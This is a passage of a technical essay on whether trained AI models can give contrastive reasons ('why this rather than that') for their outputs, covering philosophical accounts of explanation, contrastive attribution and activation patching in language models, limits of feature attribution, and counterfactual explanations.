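# Whether trained AI models can give contrastive reasons for their outputs

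## What is a contrastive reason, and what would make one true of a model?

A contrastive reason explains why one thing happened rather than a particular alternative. Philosophers of explanation call the thing that happened the fact and the alternative the foil, and many of them hold that a request for an explanation nearly always involves both, even when the speaker names only one. People who want a trained model's output explained, such as a refused loan or a suggested diagnosis, usually have an alternative in mind. A refused applicant wants to know why the lender's model refused her instead of approving her. A language model will readily answer a question like that in fluent English, but to determine whether the answer is true, we first need an account of what would make it true.

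### The missing foil

The American bank robber Willie Sutton supposedly told a journalist that he robbed banks because that's where the money is. *Contrastive Explanation* (Miller, 2018) credits the philosopher Alan Garfinkel with using the story as an example in 1981. According to Garfinkel, the journalist wanted to know why Sutton robbed banks rather than not robbing at all, but Sutton explained why he robbed banks rather than other places. His reply answers the second question but not the first, so we can't judge whether it explains anything until we specify the foil, the alternative we are comparing with robbing banks.

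People rarely state the foil, so listeners have to work it out. To study how they do this, Besch and Gerstenberg (2026), in *Why Someone Asked 'Why'*, gave four groups, 200 people in total, the same 15 short scenes. One group read a why-question about each scene ("Why did Sally open the window?") and chose which of three alternatives the questioner had in mind as the foil. The second group judged what might happen next, before learning the outcome. The third judged which alternative was closest to what happened, and the fourth judged what could have happened instead. The fourth group's judgements, termed hindsight expectation, correlated best with the chosen foils (0.82, against 0.62 for closeness and 0.58 for prior expectation). In one scene, Frank would like cooler air, and air conditioning would cool the room better than an open window. Before the event, a reader might well expect Frank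 to do something. Once the reader learns that Sally opened the window, the likely foil becomes Sally turning on the air conditioning.

Besch and Gerstenberg then gave the task to four language models, sampling each one 50 times per scene. Llama-3.1-70B picked the most popular human foil in 12 of the 15 scenes and GPT-5.2 in 10. The two small models, Mistral-7B and Qwen2.5-7B, picked it in 6 and 5, about what guessing among three options would give. Hindsight expectation predicted the two larger models' choice of foil, but much more weakly than it predicted people's. In a stricter analysis of the individual choices, no predictor did better than a uniform guess for any of the four models. Besch and Gerstenberg conclude that people who put why-questions to a chatbot may need to spell out the foil. The study used only five underlying scenarios and a fixed menu of foils. The models also had to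 reply with a single letter, which left them no room to reason, so the scores may not apply to newer models that think at length before replying. The practical advice still holds despite these limits, because a model that answers the wrong contrast can, like Sutton, say something true without answering the question.

### Lipton's Difference Condition

Miller and others in AI have built on the philosopher Peter Lipton's account of what makes a good answer once the foil is settled. Lipton's *Contrastive Explanation* (1990) shares its title with Miller's paper. Lipton begins with the view that to explain an event is to give its cause. But every event has many causes, and most of them are no use to the person asking. In a later essay, *Making a Difference*, Lipton uses the foil to choose among them. A drought may explain why India has a famine this year rather than in other years, but it does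 not explain why the famine struck India rather than another country that had the same drought. The explanation there may be that the Indian government had failed to store food.

Explaining the fact and then pointing out that it ruled out the foil does not work for every contrast, because the two are sometimes compatible. In Lipton's counterexample, Smith contracted paresis, a late effect of untreated syphilis, and Jones did not. Smith's illness did not prevent Jones from getting it, yet we can still explain why Smith rather than Jones fell ill, because only Smith had untreated syphilis. David Lewis had proposed a better account, on which the explainer should cite a cause of the fact that would not have been a cause of the foil, had the foil occurred. His example was a trip he made to Monash University in Australia in 1979. The invitation from Monash explains why he went there rather than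 to Oxford, since it would have played no part in a trip to Oxford. His wish to be among good friends does not explain it, since he had good friends in both places. But if Oxford had invited him as well, the Monash invitation would still satisfy Lewis's requirement without explaining the choice.

The Difference Condition closes this gap by comparing what was actually the case on both sides. In the 1990 paper's wording, quoted by Miller, the explainer must cite "a causal difference between P and not-Q", where P is the fact and Q the foil. The explainer takes a cause of the fact and checks for a corresponding event in the history that led to the foil's not occurring. The cause explains the contrast if there is no such event; otherwise, the explainer has to try another cause. For example, an invitation explains the trip if only Monash sent one, but if there were two invitations, the explainer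 has to look for another difference, such as the salary.

A contrastive explanation requires much less than a full causal history, and it is often more useful. Lipton imagines a car belching black smoke. A complete explanation of the smoke would include many things the car also needs to run, and removing one of them might just stop the engine. Explaining why the car smokes rather than running normally leaves those out. Similarly, nearly everything that goes into producing one model output would also have gone into producing the alternatives.

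Lipton acknowledged that he had no general rule for deciding which missing event counts as the corresponding one. For example, Cambridge did not invite Lewis either, but that is irrelevant. He also had no rule for cases with several differences, some of which have opposing effects. The condition works smoothly only when there are two actual cases to compare. The mercury in a thermometer rose rather than fell because the temperature rose, but there is no second thermometer to compare it with. Questions about a model's output are often similar, because there was only one run and it did not produce the foil.

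Philosophers disagree about whether explanations have to be contrastive. Shan's *Contrastivism and Non-Contrastivism in Scientific Explanation* describes three views: that all scientific explanations are contrastive, that none really are, and that the dispute is merely about language. Which view is right matters little here, because the refused applicant has asked a contrastive question, and a reason that fits approval as well as refusal doesn't answer it.

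### Miller's version

Miller turned the Difference Condition into a definition that can be applied to a computer program. He uses a structural causal model, which is a set of variables with a rule for each that determines its value from the values of others. To see what would have happened under different conditions, one changes a variable and uses the rules to recompute the variables that depend on it. Miller takes his definition of a cause from Joseph Halpern and Judea Pearl. Roughly, a set of conditions is an actual cause of an outcome if the conditions and the outcome both held, if changing those conditions (perhaps while holding certain others at their actual values) would have removed the outcome, and if the set contains no unnecessary conditions.

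Miller defines a contrastive cause as a pair. One half is part of an actual cause of the fact. The other half assigns different values to the same variables and would be part of a cause of the foil in some hypothetical situation that the model allows. The two halves must not share any values, which formalizes Lipton's condition, and the pair must include every difference that qualifies. Miller illustrates the definition with a toy program that classifies small creatures by their features.

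| Type | Legs | Stinger | Eyes | Compound eyes | Wings |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spider | 8 | no | 8 | no | 0 |
| Beetle | 6 | no | 2 | yes | 2 |
| Bee | 6 | yes | 5 | yes | 4 |
| Fly | 6 | no | 5 | yes | 2 |

The program output "bee" rather than "fly" because the image shows a stinger and four wings, whereas a fly would have no stinger and two wings. Six legs are among the causes of "bee", but a fly also has six, so the legs are not part of the answer. If the foil is "spider", the legs do count, and every feature in the table belongs to the answer. The definition also covers a foil that the program could never have produced. If someone asks why it output "bee" rather than "scorpion", there is no difference to cite, and the right reply is that "scorpion" is not among its possible outputs.

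Miller distinguishes two contrastive questions. "Why P rather than Q?" contrasts an event with an alternative that never happened, while "Why P this time, but Q that time?", which he calls bi-factual, contrasts two events that happened in different situations. An applicant asks a bi-factual question when she asks why the model refused her but approved her neighbour, as does an engineer who asks why last month's version of a model gave a different answer to the same input. Bi-factual questions are easier in one respect, because nobody has to construct a hypothetical situation in which Q happens. Miller found that research on explaining AI systems had neglected them, although some clinicians using a diagnostic system in intensive care had asked to see past patients who presented in a similar way but did not necessarily receive the same diagnosis.

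His definitions assume an explainer who already knows the whole causal model. With five features and four creatures that is no great demand.

### What a trained model does

A trained model is a long piece of arithmetic with adjustable constants. The input enters as numbers. A loan application consists mostly of numbers already, and for text a lookup table converts each word or fragment of a word into a list of them. The model passes these numbers through many layers of multiplication, addition and simple non-linear steps, using constants called parameters, of which a large language model has billions. At the end it gives every possible output a raw score, known as a logit. A standard formula converts the logits z into probabilities:

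p(output i) = exp(z_i) / Σ_j exp(z_j)

Suppose a lender's model assigns "approve" a logit of 2, "refuse" a logit of 1 and "refer to a human" a logit of −1. The probabilities are about 0.705, 0.259 and 0.035. The odds of approval against refusal depend only on the gap between their logits. A gap of 1 makes approval about 2.7 times as likely as refusal, whatever the logit for referral. So the contrast between the fact (approval) and the foil (refusal) corresponds to a specific number inside the model, the difference between their logits.

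A model's policy is the rule that assigns probabilities to possible outputs for a given input. A further step selects an output, either by taking the most probable one or by drawing at random according to the probabilities. Drawing at random creates a separate problem for contrastive reasons. A language model repeats this process for each fragment of text, adding each fragment to its input before selecting the next.

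Training sets the parameters, which typically begin as random numbers. The training program runs the model on an example, measures how far the model's probabilities were from the desired answer, calculates which small change to each parameter would reduce the error, and makes those changes. It repeats this with more examples a very large number of times. In reinforcement learning, a reward takes the place of the desired answer, and the changes make highly rewarded outputs more probable. The parameters usually stay fixed after training. The procedure doesn't need to record a reason for any output. If a postcode helps to predict the answers in the training data, the parameters will come to reflect the postcode, even if nobody intended it.

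The finished model nevertheless suits Miller's treatment better than human affairs do in one way, because anyone with access to it can change a single figure in an application, leave the rest alone and run it again, whereas nobody can go back to 1979 and withdraw the invitation from Monash. The model's rules are all there to inspect, but they run through billions of parameters and intermediate values, few of which correspond to anything a person would cite as a reason. A contrastive reason for the output also has to be true of the program, whose rules need not match the way the world works. Miller points out that a real spider is a spider because of its genetic makeup, while the program outputs "spider" because of the number of legs.

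### Two tests for a stated reason

Two tests of a stated reason follow from this. The *variation test* checks whether the reason given would have been different if the output had been different. The *dependence test* checks whether the model would have produced the foil if the stated reason had not held. These names are not standard in the literature.

Suppose a lender's model uses only the postcode, approving applicants from a list of favoured districts and refusing everyone else. A separate routine writes the explanations, citing the applicant's best figure after an approval and the worst after a refusal. One applicant earns £60,000 a year, has modest debts and started her present job four months ago. She lives in a favoured district, so the model approves her, and the letter gives her high income as the reason. If she had lived across the road, in a district not on the list, the model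 would have refused her and the letter would have cited her short time in the job.

These explanations pass the variation test, because a different decision would have come with a different and fitting reason. Both letters also describe the applicant accurately, and a sensible lender might care about either figure. An auditor who read a thousand of the letters would find approvals that cite strong figures and refusals that cite weak ones, as they would if the system reported its real reasons.

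The dependence test shows that the stated reasons are false. If her income drops to £15,000 and her address stays the same, the model still approves her. If the refused version of her has ten years in the same job, the model still refuses. Changing the postcode flips the decision. The person across the road who believes her letter will wait a few years, apply again with a solid employment record, and be refused again.

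The variation test is still useful because a true contrastive reason has to pass it. A lender that told everybody "we considered your overall profile" would fail, since a reason that would have fitted the foil equally well cannot account for the difference between the actual decision and the foil. Good friends fail as a reason in Lewis's example for the same reason, because he had them at both universities. But any process that looks at the output first and then finds something suitable to say will also pass, so a competent rationaliser will pass every time.

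The dependence test needs care. A model might refuse anyone who has a bad postcode or heavy debts, and an applicant might have both. Removing either one leaves the refusal in place, so each reason fails the test by itself although both are real. On Miller's definitions the cause is then the pair, and the test has to change both together. Removing the stated reason can also produce a third output. If a lower income moves an applicant from approval to a referral, her income explains why the model approved her rather than referring her, but the test hasn't yet shown why it approved her rather than refusing her. The tester also has to decide how large a change is needed before the reason no longer holds. For example, lowering an applicant's income to £59,000 is not a fair test of "because your income is high".

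Eliezer Yudkowsky made the underlying point about human reasoning in *The Bottom Line* (2007). One of two sealed boxes contains a diamond, and signs such as a blue stamp are imperfect evidence of which one. A clever arguer offers to argue for whichever box's owner pays more. The owner of box B bids highest, so the arguer writes "And therefore, box B contains the diamond!" at the bottom of a blank page, then fills the space above with every sign that favours B. A curious inquirer lists all the signs first, works out what they imply, and then writes at the bottom that B has the diamond with 85% probability. The two pages might read alike, but different signs would have changed the inquirer's last line and not the arguer's, which depends only on the bids.

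The arguer works like the lender's letter-writing routine. If the owner of box A had paid more, the arguer would have written a different conclusion and cited different signs, so he passes the variation test. But removing the blue stamp from box B would not change his conclusion, so he fails the other test. Yudkowsky's point is that once the conclusion is on the page, nothing written above it can change how well it matches the boxes. Writing the conclusion first is a useful warning sign, but it is not quite the fault itself. *Against the Bottom Line*, a reply to the essay, argues that some process selected the conclusion and that we should ask how good that process was. Similarly, a reason written after the output can be entirely true. If the lender's routine had printed "because of your postcode", it would have written that reason just as late, but the reason would have passed both tests.

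The postcode is hardly a good reason, but the word "reason" has several senses, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reasons for Action* (2016) separates. A normative reason is a consideration that counts in favour of doing something. A motivating reason is the consideration an agent acted on, whether good or bad. A merely causal reason explains why something happened but neither favoured it nor guided anyone. In the encyclopedia's example, Othello kills Desdemona because he believes she has been unfaithful. His motivating reason is her infidelity, which never happened. The fact that he believes in it explains the killing, and he has no normative reason to kill her.

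A person can also have two good reasons for an action and act on only one of them, so having a good reason does not show that the person acted on it. The applicant's high income was a normative reason to lend to her, but it played no part in the approval. Whether a model can have motivating reasons is disputed, but the dependence test does not require an answer, because it only identifies what made the difference to the output. In the lender's model, that was the postcode, even though a postcode may be a poor reason to refuse someone a loan.

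## Can attribution methods show why a model gave one output rather than another?

The lender's model depended only on the postcode, so an auditor who suspected this could change the postcode and watch the decision flip. With a long prompt, nobody knows which of thousands of words to change. Attribution methods narrow the search by giving each part of the input, or each internal component of the model, a score for how much it contributed to the output. Researchers designed most of these methods to explain an output without comparing it to an alternative. To supply a contrastive reason, a score has to measure how much each part contributed to the fact's lead over the foil.

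### The gap between two logits

As the lender's example showed, the odds of the fact against the foil depend only on the gap between their logits. The sum in the denominator is the same for both probabilities, so it cancels when we divide one by the other, and taking the logarithm leaves:

log [ p(fact) / p(foil) ] = z_fact − z_foil

Suppose one word in a prompt adds 3 to the logits of both the fact and the foil. Both outputs may go from unlikely to likely, but the difference between their logits stays the same, and so do the odds between them. The word helps explain why the model produced the fact at all, but not why it produced the fact rather than the foil. The six legs in Miller's toy program were irrelevant to "bee rather than fly" for the same reason. Subtracting probabilities instead of logits doesn't cancel the shared effect. If two outputs go from 0.2 and 0.1 to 0.4 and 0.2, the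 gap doubles even though the odds are still two to one.

*Interpreting Language Models with Contrastive Explanations* (Yin and Neubig, 2022) applied this idea to language models. It took three existing ways of scoring a prompt's tokens (the words and word fragments a model reads) and replaced the fact's logit with the difference between the two logits.

| Method | Ordinary score for token i | Contrastive score for token i |
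|---|---|---|
| Gradient norm | ‖∇ᵢ z_fact(x)‖₁ | ‖∇ᵢ [z_fact(x) − z_foil(x)]‖₁ |
| Gradient × input | ∇ᵢ z_fact(x) · xᵢ | ∇ᵢ [z_fact(x) − z_foil(x)] · xᵢ |
| Input erasure | z_fact(x) − z_fact(x₋ᵢ) | [z_fact(x) − z_fact(x₋ᵢ)] − [z_foil(x) − z_foil(x₋ᵢ)] |

Here x is the whole prompt and xᵢ is the list of numbers that represents token i. The gradient ∇ᵢ measures how fast a logit changes with each of those numbers. The gradient norm adds up the sizes of these rates and ignores their signs, so it can show that a token matters but not which output it favours. Gradient × input multiplies each rate by the corresponding number in xᵢ and adds the results to give a signed score. Input erasure sets the token's numbers to zero (x₋ᵢ), runs the model again and records the change. Erasure measures the effect of an actual change to the input, which the gradient methods only estimate, but it needs an extra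 run for every token.

Yin and Neubig's main example is the prompt "Can you stop the dog from", which GPT-2, a language model from 2019, continues with "barking". Ordinary gradient × input usually gives the highest score to the token right before the prediction, here "from". That token rules out words without "-ing", but "crying" and "walking" fit after it as well as "barking" does. The logits below are invented to show how erasure separates the contrasts, and they leave out every other word the model might produce.

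| Prompt | barking | crying | walking | barking − crying | barking − walking |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole prompt | 5.0 | 4.0 | 3.5 | 1.0 | 1.5 |
| Without "dog" | 3.5 | 4.2 | 2.2 | −0.7 | 1.3 |
| Without "stop" | 4.5 | 3.6 | 4.4 | 0.9 | 0.1 |

Erasing "dog" lowers the lead of "barking" over "crying" from 1.0 to −0.7, so its contrastive score is 1.7. The score for "stop" on that contrast is only 0.1. When the foil is "walking", the scores are 0.2 for "dog" and 1.4 for "stop". So "dog" explains why the model output "barking" rather than "crying", and "stop" explains why it output "barking" rather than "walking". The ordinary scores hide this difference because "dog" adds 1.5 to "barking" and "stop" adds only 0.5, which makes "dog" look like the better explanation whatever the foil. But "dog" also adds 1.3 to "walking", so it has little effect on the lead of "barking" over "walking".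 "Stop" affects that lead mostly by lowering the score of "walking" by 0.9.

Only "dog" passes the dependence test. Without it, "crying" has the highest logit of the three words, so a model that always picks the most probable word would produce the foil. "Stop" accounts for nearly all of the lead of "barking" over "walking", but without it "barking" still leads by 0.1, so removing it would not have produced the foil. A high contrastive score therefore does not guarantee that a reason passes the test. Erasing "dog" also leaves odd English ("Can you stop the from"), which may cause part of the change in the logits.

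### How much the contrast helps

Yin and Neubig tested their scores on BLiMP, a set of paired English sentences in which only one of each pair is grammatical. In "Many teenagers were helping themselves", the word "teenagers" rules out "herself", so an explanation of that contrast should rank "teenagers" highly. They measured this by mean reciprocal rank, which is 1 if the relevant word always comes first and 0.5 if it always comes second. For GPT-2, on sentences where a pronoun has to match someone's gender, using the contrastive version raised the mean reciprocal rank from 0.478 to 0.809 for gradient norm and from 0.764 to 0.964 for erasure. Random scores got 0.718, so ordinary gradient norm did worse than chance.

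The contrastive versions did not always help. In one set of sentences like "Eva has scared these children", where the noun has to match "these", switching from the ordinary to the contrastive version lowered the score for gradient × input from 0.983 to 0.603 and for erasure from 0.604 to 0.363. Ordinary gradient × input tends to favour the preceding token, which is "these" in this example, and that may explain its high score. For most methods, the benefit of the contrast grew with the distance between the relevant word and the prediction.

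This test assumes that the model relies on the word a grammarian would point to. If it relies on something else, an accurate attribution will score poorly. Ferrando, Gállego and colleagues (2023) later dropped two of the sentence sets for a related reason in *Explaining How Transformers Use Context to Build Predictions*. In "Many people have hidden away", the model could get the plural from "many" as easily as from "people".

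Yin and Neubig also ran a user study, in which ten graduate students in machine learning saw a prompt and two candidate words and guessed which one GPT-2 had preferred. They guessed correctly 61.38% of the time with no explanation. Gradient × input raised this to 64.00%, and its contrastive version to 65.62%. Erasure raised it to 63.12%, and contrastive erasure to 64.62%. Adding the contrast therefore improved accuracy by about 1.5 percentage points across 4,000 answers, which only just reached the usual threshold for statistical significance. On the half of the examples where GPT-2 had preferred the wrong word, accuracy with contrastive explanations was 52.25%, barely above the 50% expected from random guessing. The students found contrastive erasure useful 64.88% of the time, compared with 46.50% for ordinary erasure, a much larger increase than the one in their accuracy.

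### Looking inside the model

The same subtraction works on a model's internal numbers. Just before its last step, a typical classifier has turned the input into a single list of numbers, h. It computes each output's logit by multiplying h by a list of weights for that output, so the gap between two logits is

z_fact − z_foil = (w_fact − w_foil) · h

Jacovi, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2021), in *Contrastive Explanations for Model Interpretability*, call the difference between the two lists of weights u. If we picture h as an arrow in many dimensions, only its component along u affects the choice between fact and foil, because everything at right angles to u supports both equally. Their method keeps the component along u and discards the rest, which isolates the contrast at the model's last step. They then remove a word or a concept and measure the change in p(fact) / [p(fact) + p(foil)],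 a share that depends only on the logit difference.

They tried this on a model that reads short biographies and predicts the person's profession. In the data, 9% of paralegals were men, compared with 62% of attorneys. When they erased gender from the model's internal representations, the largest effect they found for any pair of professions was on "paralegal rather than attorney", at 0.804 on a scale with a maximum of 1. The next largest, "professor rather than teacher", was 0.225. Masking names and pronouns in the text gave a similar pattern, with a substantial effect on "paralegal rather than attorney" and almost none on "paralegal rather than composer". Attorneys' and paralegals' biographies have much in common, and the model was using gender to tell them apart. Like the postcode, gender is a causal reason for these outputs but a poor normative one. Their erasure technique removes only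 information that a linear formula can recover, and only near the end of the model, so a small score does not prove that a concept played no part earlier in the model.

Ferrando and colleagues trace the logit difference back through all the layers with a method called ALTI-Logit. Most modern language models are transformers, in which each layer adds its results to a running total, and a linear step converts the final total into logits. The logit difference is therefore a sum with one term for each component that added to the total. The layers also mix information between words, so the total at the position of "dog" soon contains information from other words. ALTI-Logit estimates how much of each contribution comes from each word and divides it accordingly. In their illustration, two positions contribute 10 and 4 to a logit, and the word "upon" accounts for half of the first and a quarter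 of the second, so "upon" receives 10 × ½ + 4 × ¼ = 6. Subtracting the word's figure for the foil gives the contrastive score. On the grammar tests, ALTI-Logit matched the expected evidence better than the gradient and erasure methods did. When GPT-2 chose "has" rather than "have", ALTI-Logit identified the subject of the sentence, "report". The other three methods missed it and disagreed with one another.

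A breakdown of this kind covers only the run that took place. If a component had added something different, later layers would have responded to the change, and the sum cannot show how. *Activation patching* measures this directly, by replacing a component's output (its activation) and letting the rest of the model recompute. Take a prompt such as "After Lee and Evelyn went to the lake, Lee gave a grape to". The fact is "Evelyn" and the foil is "Lee". The researcher also needs a second prompt that reverses the preference, for example one in which Evelyn gives the grape. The procedure is as follows:

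1. Run the model on the original prompt, store its activations and record the logit difference, D_original.
2. Run it on the second prompt and record D_second, using the same fact and foil.
3. Run the second prompt again, but overwrite one component's activation with the stored one, let the later layers recompute, and record D_patched.

The component's effect is the fraction of the original difference that the patch restores:

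effect = (D_patched − D_second) / (D_original − D_second)

For example, if the values are 3 for the original prompt, −3 for the second and 1 after patching, the effect is 4/6, or two-thirds. The experimenter changes one internal component and reruns the model, which tests whether the output depends on that component. The second prompt also supplies the comparison case that Lipton's condition needs, because it produced an actual run in which the foil scored higher.

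The result of patching depends on the choice of second prompt. If the two prompts differ only in who gives the grape, patching finds the components that carry that information, but not those that only recognise a sentence about giving. Wang and colleagues (2023), who studied this task in GPT-2, found parts of the model that take over when the parts normally responsible stop working. Patching or removing a single component may then have little effect even though that component was responsible for the output, just as a loan refused on two sufficient grounds would still be refused if one were removed.

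### Real errors and recent methods

Unlike grammar pairs, real errors usually don't come with a ready-made foil. In *Contrastive Attribution in the Wild*, Tan, Zhang and colleagues (2026) examined small Qwen3 models' mistakes on standard tests of instruction-following, coding, mathematics and multi-step tasks. For each mistake, they tried to find the earliest wrong token and an alternative that would have led the model to a correct answer. They also required the wrong token's logit to exceed the alternative's by more than 1. Only 17.0% of the failures on multi-step tasks and 40.7% of those in mathematics met these conditions, which suggests that many wrong answers have no single point where one clear foil would have corrected them.

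For the errors that qualified, Tan and colleagues split the logit difference among the input tokens by working backwards through the layers. In one case, the prompt asked for a Shakespearean travel plan without commas, and the smallest model wrote a comma where "and" would have been acceptable. The word "commas" in the instruction should have counted against the comma, as it did in a larger model, but it did not. The error is explained here by a relevant word's lack of influence, and lack of influence was the most common pattern across all four tests. Such a diagnosis relies on the researchers' view of what the model should have used, and two of them checked the readings by hand.

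The method was least successful with arithmetic. After writing that 1.0175 to the power of 20 is about 1.4, the model continued with "0" instead of "1", and the scores did not show why. Masking about two of the top-scoring tokens was enough, on average, to stop the model from producing its wrong token. That is encouraging evidence that the output depended on those tokens, although the model could stop producing the wrong token without producing the correct one.

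Contrastive scores for images go back at least to *Contrastive Explanations in Neural Networks* (2020), which adapted a popular heat-map method to explain, for instance, why a classifier labelled a bird a spoonbill rather than a flamingo. In *Contrastive Concept Importance*, Visser, Roberts and Hammer (2026) score visual concepts instead of pixels. They group a model's internal activity into ten recurring patterns for each class and divide the logit difference among them. For "beagle rather than English foxhound", several patterns reflect features that both hounds share, so they strongly raise both logits and their effects partly cancel. One pattern that counts as evidence for "beagle" under ordinary scores favours the foxhound in this comparison. Across 202 pairs of classes, removing the two top-ranked patterns shifted the logit difference more than removing random ones. The advantage over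 ordinary importance scores was clearest for patterns that favoured the foil. Visser and colleagues trust the order and sign of their scores more than the exact sizes, because the ten patterns reproduce the model's activity only approximately.

A contrast can also come from comparing real examples. *Contrast-CAT* (2025) explains a text classifier's decision by comparing its activations on the input with its activations on texts from a different class. The attributions were best with this kind of reference and worst with references from the same class, as we would expect from the Difference Condition.

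*DeltaTrace* (2026) scores how much each prompt token contributed to the probability of a whole passage, including a model's written reasoning. The scores add up to the total change in that probability when those tokens are masked. This avoids having to find one decisive token, but the method doesn't compare the passage with a foil, so the scores still answer a plain why-question rather than a contrastive one.

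### Two warnings from image models

Cynthia Rudin (2019), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions and Use Interpretable Models Instead*, argued that many saliency maps, which highlight the pixels with the highest attributions, show which parts of an image a model uses but not what it does with them. In her example, a photograph of a husky produces almost the same map for "Siberian husky" as for "transverse flute", so the map cannot explain why the model chose one over the other. Contrastive scores partly answer this objection because they subtract what the two maps share. However, they still don't show what the model detected in the highlighted area. A patch over the dog's face could mean its eyes, its fur or the shape of its muzzle.

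Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) tested whether saliency maps depend on what a model has learned in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*. They replaced a trained image model's parameters with random numbers, one layer after another, and drew the maps again. Maps that depend on what the model has learned should change. Plain gradients passed this check, but two popular methods, Guided Backpropagation and Guided Grad-CAM, still produced similar maps when the model's upper layers were random. Much of what these maps showed was the outline of the object in the photograph, which anyone could find without the model. The check resembles the variation test, except that it varies the model instead of the output. Like that test, it can show that a method is unfaithful but not that it is faithful.

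### What attributions cannot reveal about changed inputs

*Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022; published in PNAS in 2024) proves that, for an important family of methods, using a feature's attribution to infer how a small change in that feature would affect the output can be no better than guessing. If an applicant learns from such a method that her income contributed strongly to her approval, she can't safely conclude that a little more income would have helped her further or that a little less would have hurt.

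The family consists of methods that are both *complete* and *linear*. A method is complete if its scores add up to the difference between the model's output for this input and its average output for some baseline, such as the training data or a blank image. It is linear if, whenever a model adds up separate functions of each feature, each feature's score depends only on its own function. Two of the most widely used methods, SHAP and integrated gradients, have both properties. SHAP averages a feature's effect over many combinations of the other features, and integrated gradients adds up the gradient along a path from the baseline to the input.

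In an invented model whose only feature is income, the baseline of £20,000 gets a score of 0 and the applicant's £60,000 gets a score of 1. Completeness then requires the attribution for income to be 1, however the score behaves at other incomes. The attribution is therefore the same whether the score rises steadily with income or peaks at £50,000 and is already falling by £60,000, in which case a small raise would lower her score.

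The theorem extends this to models with many features. Pick any two ways the model might behave near the applicant, such as rising or falling with income. For any rule that decides between them using only the attribution, the worst-case rates satisfy

specificity ≤ 1 − sensitivity

Sensitivity is how reliably the rule detects one behaviour, and specificity is how reliably it avoids reporting that behaviour when the other is present. Tossing a coin without looking at the model would do as well as the rule. For any chosen behaviour near the input and any chosen attribution, the proof constructs a model that has both by adjusting what the model does elsewhere.

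The result holds when the feature can vary over an interval around its actual value, some of the baseline lies outside the range of changes in question, and the set of possible models includes functions made of a few straight pieces joined together, as the set of ordinary neural networks does. It limits what we can guarantee for every model in such a set, and does not imply that a particular attribution is wrong. But Bilodeau and colleagues also trained networks on eight standard datasets and found that SHAP and integrated gradients performed close to guessing in almost every experiment. Simpler methods based on the model's behaviour near the input sometimes did much better on tabular data, though not on images.

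The theorem also applies to contrastive versions of SHAP and integrated gradients, because the difference between two logits, like a single logit, is a number that depends on the input. *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026), a later preprint, argues that no ranking of strongly correlated features can be faithful, stable and complete at once. Its proof relies on equally good models that use such features differently, so it is more relevant to claims about what models in general rely on than to claims about why one particular model gave one output.

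Bilodeau and colleagues' result does not cover some questions. If the model is linear, most attribution methods describe it correctly. This may help Visser and colleagues, who apply integrated gradients near the end of the network. If only linear steps remain between their concepts and the logits, the scores are exact for changes to the concepts, though not for changes to the photograph. The plain gradient is also reliable for sufficiently small changes. Input erasure is not complete, since "dog" and "stop" in the barking example together score 1.8 against a gap of 1.0. A token's erasure score accurately measures the effect of zeroing out that token in the prompt, but does not guarantee anything about other changes.

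The most dependable alternative is to run the model on the changed inputs. Bilodeau and colleagues calculate that, for ten features and a model whose output cannot change too abruptly, about 20,000 runs would show whether a 5% change in the features moves the output by more than 1%, with no false positives and over 90% of real effects detected. The number of runs grows exponentially with the number of features, so this is practical for a loan form but not for the multi-step tasks that Tan and colleagues studied, where the average prompt was more than 12,000 tokens long. Attribution can still help choose which few tokens to change first.

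## Do counterfactual explanations find the reason, or only a way to change the output?

A counterfactual explanation is a changed input that would have produced the foil. Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017), in *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*, proposed giving such explanations to people affected by automated decisions. For example, a lender might tell an applicant who earns £30,000 that it would have approved her loan if she earned £45,000. She could then understand the decision, contest it or act on it without knowing how the model works. The dependence test starts from a stated reason, whereas a counterfactual search starts from the foil and looks for a change that produces it. Any change it finds should therefore pass the test, but it is less clear that the change is the reason for the output.

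### The nearest approval

Usually a great many changed inputs would produce the foil. An income of a million pounds would also have got the applicant her loan, but telling her so wouldn't help much. Wachter and colleagues therefore look for the closest input that would do it, by searching for the x′ that makes this sum as small as possible:

λ · (f(x′) − y′)² + d(x, x′)

Here x is the original input, x′ is the changed one, f(x′) is the model's score for x′, and y′ is a score that would yield the foil. The first term penalises x′ for missing y′, and d measures the distance between x′ and x. The number λ sets how much a miss counts relative to distance. Like training, the search takes small steps that reduce the sum, but it changes the input and keeps the parameters fixed.

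Suppose a lender's score is twice the applicant's income, in tens of thousands of pounds, plus her years employed, and approval needs 10. An applicant with an income of 3 and 2 years employed scores 8, so the lender refuses her. Raising either her income or her years employed to 4 would bring her score to 10. If the distance is the sum of the changes, the higher income is 1 away and the longer employment is 2 away, so the search changes her income. With λ at 1, it stops at an income of 3.875 and a score of 9.75, because getting any closer to 10 would increase the distance by more than it reduced the first term. With λ at 100, it reaches a score of 9.9975. Wachter and colleagues keep increasing λ until the result is close enough to the target.

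Other ways of measuring distance give other answers for the same applicant and the same lender:

| Distance | Closest approved applicant | Explanation it suggests |
|---|---|---|
| Sum of the changes | income 4, 2 years | Her income was too low |
| Sum of the changes, each divided by the feature's typical spread (say 1 for income and 4 for years) | income 3, 4 years | She had not worked long enough |
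| Sum of the squared changes | income 3.8, 2.4 years | Both were slightly too low |

Wachter and colleagues suggest dividing each change by the feature's spread as a sensible first choice. They measure spread by the median absolute deviation, which is the median gap between people's values and the median value. A change then counts for less if people differ a lot on that feature. Adding up absolute changes also tends to leave most features unchanged, which keeps the explanation short, whereas squaring favours many small changes over one large one. But the choice of income over years employed as the reason for the refusal comes entirely from the distance measure, not from the lender's rule.

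The same thing happened with a small neural network that predicted law students' first-year grades from their race, earlier grades and scores on the LSAT entrance exam. Wachter and colleagues asked what would have lowered one strong student's prediction to the average. When they measured distance by squared changes in raw units, the answer included cutting the student's grade-point average from 3.7 to an impossible −1.6. When they used absolute changes divided by each input's spread, the grade-point average stayed at 3.7 and the LSAT score fell from 48 to 32.4.

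### Reasons that consist in something missing

Sometimes the difference between fact and foil is a feature that the input lacks. A patient with a cough, a cold and a fever could have flu or pneumonia, and a doctor may decide on flu because the patient has no chills and isn't coughing up sputum. Dhurandhar, Chen and colleagues (2018), in *Explanations based on the Missing*, call features like these pertinent negatives, meaning features whose absence is necessary for the classification. Their method looks for the smallest addition δ to the input x that would change the class, by minimising

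c · f_neg(δ) + β‖δ‖₁ + ‖δ‖₂² + γ‖x + δ − AE(x + δ)‖₂²

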